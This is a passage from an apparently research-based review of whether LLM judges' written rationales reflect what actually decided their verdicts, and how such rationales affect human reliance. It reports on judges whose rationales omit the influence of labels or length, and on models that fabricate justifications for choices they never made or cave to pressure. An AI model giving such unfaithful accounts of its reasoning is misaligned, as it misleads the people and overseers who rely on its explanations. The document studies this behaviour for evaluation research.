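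On the factual ELI5 questions, the same model mentioned education in 76% of its rationales and dates in 57%. Gemma mentioned them in 58% and 46%. Some judges therefore refer to labels often, despite the paper's title. A judge that does so on factual questions may hardly ever do so on stories, so a tester can't assume that faithfulness measured on one kind of task carries over to another.

Mentioning a label doesn't prove that the judge used it. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of rationales, yet swapping "Black" and "White" shifted its verdicts by only three points. Gemma mentioned ethnicity in 25%, and the swap caused no net shift in its verdicts. Either the labels hardly affected these verdicts or they affected them equally in both directions. Gender labels produced only small, inconsistent shifts, and no rationale mentioned them.

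*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the same objection to counting mentions, since a model may repeat a hint and then reject it, or repeat it while relying on its own reasoning. The researchers therefore had a language model look for statements that the hint had influenced the answer. When they compared the models' decisions with human ones, only 36% of the statements gpt-oss-20b flagged were real acknowledgements, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. An automatic count of acknowledgements can therefore depend heavily on which model does the counting.

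### What a label test can establish

When the verdict follows the label and the rationale never mentions it, the test shows that the label had an unreported influence, but the stated reason may still have contributed. Suppose the runny yolk adds 1 to the log-odds in favour of the 12-minute answer, and an "expert" label adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever response has it. The log-odds for the 12-minute answer are 2.5 when it has the label, so it wins, and −0.5 when the other answer has the label, so it loses. The label decided the verdict, but the yolk also counted, so a rationale that mentions only the yolk is incomplete but not made up.

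A judge that passes the test may still give incomplete reasons. If exchanging the labels never changes its verdicts, the researchers have ruled out only the influence of the labels they tried. The judge could still favour longer responses, bulleted lists or phrases that resemble its own writing without mentioning them, so no finite set of label tests can show that its reasons are complete.

### True, inverted and meaningless labels

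In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to remove real differences in quality so that any change could only come from the labels. In most of their tests, one language model wrote both summaries of a document. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Most of the documents were not much longer than the 500-word summaries the prompt asked for, so the summaries had little room to differ in coverage.

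The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They saw each pair of summaries under four conditions: with no labels, with one summary labelled as written by a language model and the other by older software, with those labels swapped, and with meaningless badges. The researchers call the unswapped labels true, although here a language model had written both summaries. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 under a plain prompt for a verdict and a short explanation.

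| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Inverted labels | Meaningless labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Labels clearly changed the verdicts, even when they meant nothing, but the paper's results conflict on how. If the judges favoured the "language model" label, inverting the labels should have made them choose summary 2. Instead, every judge chose summary 1 at least 75% of the time. In another table, inverting the labels moved the same judges 21 to 25 points towards summary 2. Either one of these results is wrong or they measure different things.

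Labels also had little effect when the two texts were identical. The judges declared a tie 97.6% to 98.7% of the time, even though the labels differed. A label may sway them only when the texts differ at least slightly.

### Quoting the evidence before scoring

Tapwal and colleagues also compared the plain prompt with two others. The criteria prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency for the judge to consider. With the evidence-first prompt, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted supporting passages, without naming a winner. It then scored both summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes, which it could no longer edit. Finally, the scores determined the verdict, and the justification had to refer to the notes.

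In one test, the judge gave a verdict based on the inverted labels and then received the "true" ones. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed after the correction.

| Judge | Plain | Criteria | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 85 | 80 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78 | 80 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 76 | 76 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83 | 82 | 18 |
| Zephyr 7B | 82 | 80 | 15 |

The researchers give no confidence intervals, but random variation can't explain these gaps. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of a rate near 80% is about 1.3 points.

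Why the verdicts changed is less clear. Under the plain prompt, Mistral and Zephyr reportedly chose summary 1 every time, with both inverted and "true" labels. Replacing one set of labels with the other should then have changed no verdicts, but 76% of Mistral's and 82% of Zephyr's changed. The correction itself may have prompted the judges to revise, regardless of its content. Tapwal and colleagues report no control in which they asked the judge to reconsider without changing the labels.

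The evidence-first prompt is also stable partly because it often produces ties. It did so on 82% to 92% of pairs with inverted labels, while the plain prompt produced none. The human check showed that a tie is usually the right answer for these pairs, but allowing ties wasn't enough to protect a judge from the labels. The criteria prompt gave ties on 71% to 84% of pairs without labels and only 7% to 21% of pairs with inverted labels. It is unknown whether the evidence-first prompt still finds the better summary when there is one. In a separate test, the judges almost always preferred a language model's summary to one from older software, but the researchers don't report which prompt they used.

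Considering each criterion made the judges easier to mislead with padding. The researchers added repetitive text to one summary and measured what share of the resulting movement went towards it:

padding share = movement towards the padded summary / all movement, including movement into ties

The share was 0.90 to 0.97 with the criteria prompt, 0.35 to 0.70 with the plain prompt and at most 0.18 with the evidence-first prompt. This share can make a small effect look large, because it would be 1 if only two verdicts in 100 changed and both moved towards the padded summary. The padded summary gained 9 to 14 points with the criteria prompt, 4 to 11 with the plain prompt and up to 2 with the evidence-first prompt. The criteria prompt did worst on both measures, perhaps because a judge can count extra length as completeness.

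The researchers call the criteria prompt "structured chain-of-thought", but the version they print has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. The result is therefore poor evidence that reasoning through criteria before choosing makes a judge easier to mislead.

The study's evidence about the rationales themselves is weaker still. The researchers turned each explanation into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and compared the explanations a judge gave with and without labels when its verdict stayed the same:

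distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

The reported distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 would require cosine similarities of −0.50 to −0.62, which are implausible for two explanations about the same summaries. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold, and the figures may be that share instead. An embedding distance doesn't show whether the judge gave a different reason or worded the same reason differently. The researchers describe these measures as relative diagnostics and say that people still need to check them.

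Writing the evidence first does not guarantee that the stated reason is what decided the verdict, even if it makes the verdict more stable. The printed prompt shows the labels while the judge is writing its notes, so a label could affect which passages the judge quotes. The judge is told to score from the notes alone, but it can still use the summaries because they remain in the prompt.

### Changing the reason instead of the label

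Another way to test a stated reason is to change the feature it names. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *RewardExplainer* for three scalar reward models, using a separate language model to propose why one response had scored higher than the other. If the proposed reason was "includes a worked example", they added a worked example to the lower-scoring response and removed the one in the higher-scoring response. The first edit should raise that response's score and the second should lower the other's if the reason is correct.

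Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's proposed reasons passed both checks. He and colleagues then trained smaller models to prefer reasons that had passed, which raised the rate to between 38% and 48%. Plausible reasons therefore often fail to predict what a reward model responds to. Some failures may come from the rewriting, since adding an example can also make a response longer or less clear. These explanations came from an outside model, so the results don't show how well a judge explains its own verdicts.

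Researchers can also edit a model's written notes before it decides. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the notes into the right decision. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false and adding up the points for those marked true. If the researchers change a two-point statement from true to false, the grade should fall by two points.

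Across 12 models, the grade matched the model's own checklist on 63% of answers on average, but it matched both before and after the edit on only 46%. In a fact-checking task, the figures were 72% and 49%. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did especially badly on a task that involved predicting a short program's output. Its answer matched its written trace 74% of the time before the edit, but both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. The model could probably work out the output from the program itself and ignore the edited trace.

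Models followed an edit that introduced a mistake more readily than one that corrected a mistake. Stronger instructions helped only a little, but most of the problem disappeared when the model passed its checklist to a program that computed the result. Having a program add up the scores would also make an evidence-first judge easier to trust, because only the scores could then decide the verdict, though a label could still affect the scores.

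These tasks don't involve comparing two responses, and the researchers switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode. The results still show that a decision can agree with the text before it without depending on that text, so agreement alone can't establish that a judge that writes its rationale before its verdict relied on that rationale.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested how verdicts and justifications affect each other in a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing words in any order. The model's task was to check factual claims. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict and let the model write the justification, 44% of the justifications contradicted that verdict and supported the right answer. When they gave the model flawed justifications and had it fill in the verdict, they found that the verdict depended strongly on the justification. Such a model may settle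 on a verdict early and still rely on its justification afterwards.

### Reasons for a choice the judge did not make

A judge can also write a convincing reason for a verdict it never gave. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose between two responses and then told them, without any pressure, that they had chosen the other one. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A "stays focused, clear, and relevant".

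Such reversals were uncommon for most models. Nine of the 15 accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The first answer was still in the conversation, so a model could check what it had written. When Wu had the models give a label without reasons in the first turn, acceptance rose significantly for four of them. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still identified the error almost every time.

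Wu also correctly told the models what they had chosen but pressed them to change it. The 13 models gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. This makes the missing control in *Faithful or Fabricated?* more important, because a second message can change a verdict without giving the judge any new information about the responses.

People can also justify a choice they did not make. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses, then secretly swapped in the rejected response when asking for their reasons. They did not notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected. The human reasons that several training methods treat as the reference may therefore also be unfaithful. But neither this experiment nor the one on models shows that the reasons given for real choices are false.

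*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a similar gap in thinking text, which influences a model's answer without the model acknowledging it. The researchers insert a reason to leave something out of the answer into the model's thinking, then ask the model why it left that out. They classify each explanation as disclosing the inserted reason, inventing another or avoiding the question.

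### Looking inside the model

A judge's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, can reveal influences that its rationale leaves out. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the judges' verdicts matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, while a small classifier trained on the same models' activations reached 84.6%. Much of that came from simple cues, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After the researchers removed the effects of length, position and other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels.

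A judge can therefore have information about which response is better and still choose the other. This may also help explain correct but unfaithful reasons. For example, a model that detects the error about the yolk could mention it in the rationale even if length decided the verdict.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed the activations inside 41 judges. In the median judge, a change 58% of the way through the network was enough to reverse the verdict, although the verdict became directly readable only at 91%. They also found and switched off pathways that carried position and length bias. They distinguish three claims: that the activations contain some information, that changing them changes the verdict, and that the judge used that information when it chose. Their experiments support only the first two. They examined only verdicts, so testing a rationale would take a further step, such as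 checking whether it mentions length on pairs where switching off the length pathway reverses the choice.

A judge's activations can also be used to predict, before it gives a verdict, whether that verdict would change if the two responses swapped places. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found this in all four judges tested, though it does not claim that the judges use this signal. Still, a rationale that praises the winner's accuracy would deserve less confidence if the activations suggested that the other response would win in the opposite order.

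*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) studies a judge that reasons in compressed internal states instead of words. The researchers changed the judging criterion to favour a particular response, saved the resulting states and inserted them into a run with the original prompt. On 398 pairs, this raised the log-odds of that response by 2.75 on average, enough to turn an even chance into 94%. The hidden reasoning therefore influenced the verdict, but a user can't read it and would have to rely on whatever explanation the judge wrote separately.

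## How written reasons affect people's trust

A rationale that leaves out what decided the verdict can still convince the person reading it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment from *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024). In that experiment, people who saw only unfaithful explanations trusted the responses as much as people who saw only genuine ones. Asking readers whether they trust a judge model therefore doesn't show whether its rationales help them.

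### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief or attitude about a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what people do, such as accepting or rejecting the judge's verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and measures both. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones. Accepting wrong verdicts is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance.

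Suppose a preference model picks the better response in 80 of 100 pairs. Readers see each pick and make the final choice, so rejecting a pick means choosing the other response. Suppose also that without written reasons, readers accept 85% of the correct picks and 50% of the wrong ones, and that with written reasons, they accept 95% and 70%.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
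| Right verdicts accepted, of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, of 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Wrong verdicts rejected, of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Final choices that are right, of 100 | 78 | 82 |

The rationales raise final accuracy from 78% to 82%, above the judge's own 80%. But readers also accept 14 wrong verdicts instead of 10, so they are worse at catching the judge's mistakes.

With these acceptance rates, the effect on accuracy depends on how good the judge is. If a is the share of verdicts that are right,

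change in final accuracy = 0.10 × a − 0.20 × (1 − a)

Rationales leave final accuracy unchanged when the judge is right on two-thirds of pairs. If the judge were right on only 60 of 100 pairs, the same rationales would lower final accuracy by two points. When a study reports only overall accuracy, its result may therefore reflect the judge it used more than the rationales.

### When readers can't check the answer

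Palod and colleagues measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants said whether each of the model's answers was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

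There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's full thinking text, a summary of that text, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. The table gives percentages. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Explanation rated helpful |
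|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | – |
| Full thinking text | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 56.5 |
| Summary of thinking | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 64.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 83.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that thinking text and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether right or wrong, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell which were right. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but the full thinking text left it unchanged and the summary lowered it slightly. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge, but the other groups had the same limits. People who saw the full thinking text judged answers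 correctly 60.4% of the time, the same rate as those who saw both sides.

The differences are also small for a study of this size. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about seven points. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, which could easily be chance. The full thinking text raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points, which is better evidence of a real effect, though each person made four judgements and these aren't fully independent.

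Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, and these ratings are a clearer warning. They gave the highest rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards. They gave the lowest to the full thinking text, which R1 had produced while working out the answer.

### Better accuracy and missed errors

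A small study of a different task found a large benefit. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Trust*, asked 20 volunteers 12 questions about how far one member of a network should trust another, given the trust relationships around them. With a language model's explanations, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. These are probably relative increases, for example from 60% of answers right to 77%. If all 20 people answered all 12 questions in both conditions, the difference in accuracy would be a multiple of 1/240, or about 0.42 percentage points, and 28.97 isn't.

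The volunteers weren't comparing two responses, and the main results don't separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. If the explanations mostly pointed to the right answer, people who simply followed them would have become more accurate and more confident.

A larger experiment by Irons and colleagues shows that overall accuracy can be misleading. Their 162 participants checked facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about conservation, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search, and a third saw only a language model's explanation.

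The paper gives overall acceptance and accuracy for each group. Together these determine the acceptance rates for right answers (r) and wrong answers (w):

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

The last two columns of the table come from solving these equations, so they are approximate.

| Participants saw | Seconds per answer | Trust in the AI's answers, 1–7 | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
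|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 | 4.1 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 4.3 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 5.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The three groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly. But of every 30 wrong answers, people with explanations accepted about 18, compared with 8 for people with the article and 6 for those with the paragraphs. People with explanations also reported more trust in the system than the others did, and about the same confidence in their own judgements. Acceptance increased most for answers that summarised or listed several things, which are also harder to check.

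The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes objected. A judge that names a winner before writing its rationale is in a similar position.

Earlier work found much the same. According to Palod and colleagues, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that explanations made people agree more with an AI system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. That study predates chatbot explanations, but *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared ChatGPT's explanations with retrieved passages in a fact-checking task and also found that people relied too much on explanations that were wrong.

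### Annotators who see the model's judgement first

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) comes closest to a direct test of a judge model's rationales. When a person's choice between two responses differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. So in at least 41% of cases, they found the judgement reasonable but kept their own choice.

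These figures don't show whether the explanation helped. The researchers don't say how many of the changes were improvements, and no comparison group saw the judgement without its explanation. People saw GPT-4's judgement only when their own choice differed from it, so the results also can't show how often an explanation would stop someone from noticing a mistake they shared with GPT-4.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see a pairwise verdict with or without its rationale and measured how often they accepted right and wrong verdicts, so the evidence has to come from studies of related tasks.

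A model's verdicts can influence annotators even without reasons. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, and some of them saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. Those annotators often took the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident, though they didn't work faster.

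When Schroeder and colleagues tested the language models against the assisted labels, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Such labels could inflate a judge's label accuracy in the same way. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 and human experts agreed on 85% of the pairs where neither chose a tie. If seeing GPT-4's choice led people to switch to it in 34% of the disagreements, agreement would rise to about 90% even though the judge hadn't changed. Reference labels should therefore come from people who haven't seen the judge's verdict.

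Experts with time to look can catch some errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience rate 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with a language model's scores and rationales in view. The researchers had changed 34 of the model's 120 scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They later discarded eight of these changes as invalid and analysed the other 26. The experts' agreement ratings were lower for the changed score in about 77% of random pairs of one changed and one correct score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

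The experts' average scoring error also fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points when they could see the model's judgements. But the researchers measured this only on scores they hadn't tampered with, and the person who set the correct scores had read the model's comments. The experts had also been warned to verify the model's output, and they could check the planted errors against the video. An annotator hurrying through hundreds of pairs would probably catch fewer errors.

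Experts also don't seem to accept everything in model-written critiques of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience often rejected some of the critic's comments and less often added their own. Rejecting a comment is appropriate only if the comment is bad. Critiques can also direct attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests this about AI reviews of scientific papers. In the egg example, a rationale about the irrelevant protein remark might lead a reader to judge relevance and never check the cooking time.

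The finding of over-reliance probably applies best to pairs that readers can't judge for themselves, such as two long medical answers. With two short emails, readers can form their own preference before looking at the rationale. They can also choose the other email if they reject the verdict, whereas participants in Palod and colleagues' study had no other answer to choose. On matters of taste, though, a rationale may change what the reader prefers, and then there may be no fixed right verdict to measure the effect against.

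### Reasons that a reader can check

Separating the evidence from the argument seems to reduce over-reliance. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an assistant at Google DeepMind to check whether sentences written by Gemini were true. It searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a judgement. The researchers showed different parts of this output to different groups of about 72 people. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

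When people saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged incorrectly, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding the assistant's reasoning and judgement raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but significantly lowered accuracy on the others. The quotations on their own were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong.

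Jain and colleagues found clear over-reliance when they showed the assistant's overall judgement with its reasoning or with a confidence score, but not when they showed any version without a judgement. The reasoning alone may therefore not have caused the over-reliance. A pairwise rationale normally comes with a verdict, so it resembles the riskier combination. A tester could instead show readers the judge's quotations before they choose a response and reveal the verdict afterwards.

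The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time without help, up from 75.1%. Quotations then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output, including its confidence score, lowered accuracy.

Showing people two opposing arguments gave mixed results. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, it didn't help when the assistant was right or do harm when it was wrong. They also note that earlier contrastive explanations reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. For pairwise judges, the simplest source of opposing arguments is a pair whose verdict changes when the order of the responses is swapped, because the judge has already written a case for each response.

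A judge could support choosing response 1 for the egg question in several ways. The third row assumes the user also asked for an answer of no more than ten words.

| Rationale | How a reader can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Response 1 is clearer and more helpful." | Reread both responses | Which difference the judge meant |
| "Response 2 says, 'Four minutes is plenty.'" | Find the sentence | Whether four minutes is too short |
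| "Response 2 has 12 words, two over the limit." | Count the words | How much the limit matters |
| A quoted cookbook passage on firm yolks | Read the passage | Whether the source is reliable |

Readers can test almost nothing in a rationale that offers only general praise. When a rationale quotes a response, they can confirm that the response contains those words, and a quotation from an outside source can help show that the words are wrong. Software can check the quotations and the word count before anyone reads the rationale.

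The experiments support only part of this ranking. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. In Irons and colleagues' study, people with the retrieved paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones than people with the whole article. No comparable test of countable constraints seems to exist. Counting should work well because it settles the claim quickly, but a precise claim about length could distract readers from a factual error.

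Judges often give wrong reasons for right verdicts, so a reader who rejects a verdict because of a false claim in the reason may end up with the worse response. Even a true claim doesn't prove that the judge relied on it, since the written reason can leave out things that influenced the verdict, such as labels or length.

### Testing PandaLM's claim

Wang and colleagues, who developed PandaLM, write that its output makes feedback "transparent and easily understood by humans". They contrast it with BERTScore and MAUVE, which score how closely a text resembles human writing. A named winner with a sentence of explanation is surely easier to read than a similarity score. But a readable explanation doesn't make a judge transparent, and the paper reports no test in which people read the rationales.

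A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to see the two responses alone, the responses with PandaLM's verdict, or the responses with both its verdict and its rationale. A fourth group could see the responses and verdict with a stock reason such as "clearer and more complete", to test whether PandaLM's own reasons affect trust more than a generic one does. People who had seen neither the verdicts nor the reasons would have to label which response was better. The rationales would be useful if they made people more likely to accept right verdicts but not wrong ones.

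A study would need about 390 judgements of wrong verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant rise from 50% to 60% in the share that people accept. PandaLM-7B was wrong on 407 of its 999 test pairs, so judging every pair once in each group would give roughly enough. The study would need more judgements if each person judged many pairs. Many of PandaLM-7B's errors are also false ties, which readers may treat differently from a wrongly named winner.

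Transparency has to be tested differently, because people can make better choices without understanding how PandaLM chooses. Researchers could show people the rationale "Four minutes leaves the yolk liquid" and ask which response PandaLM would choose if the second one said 12 minutes instead. They would then make that change and run PandaLM again. If people who had read the rationales predicted the new verdicts better than people who had seen only the original verdicts, that would support the claim that rationales make PandaLM more transparent.
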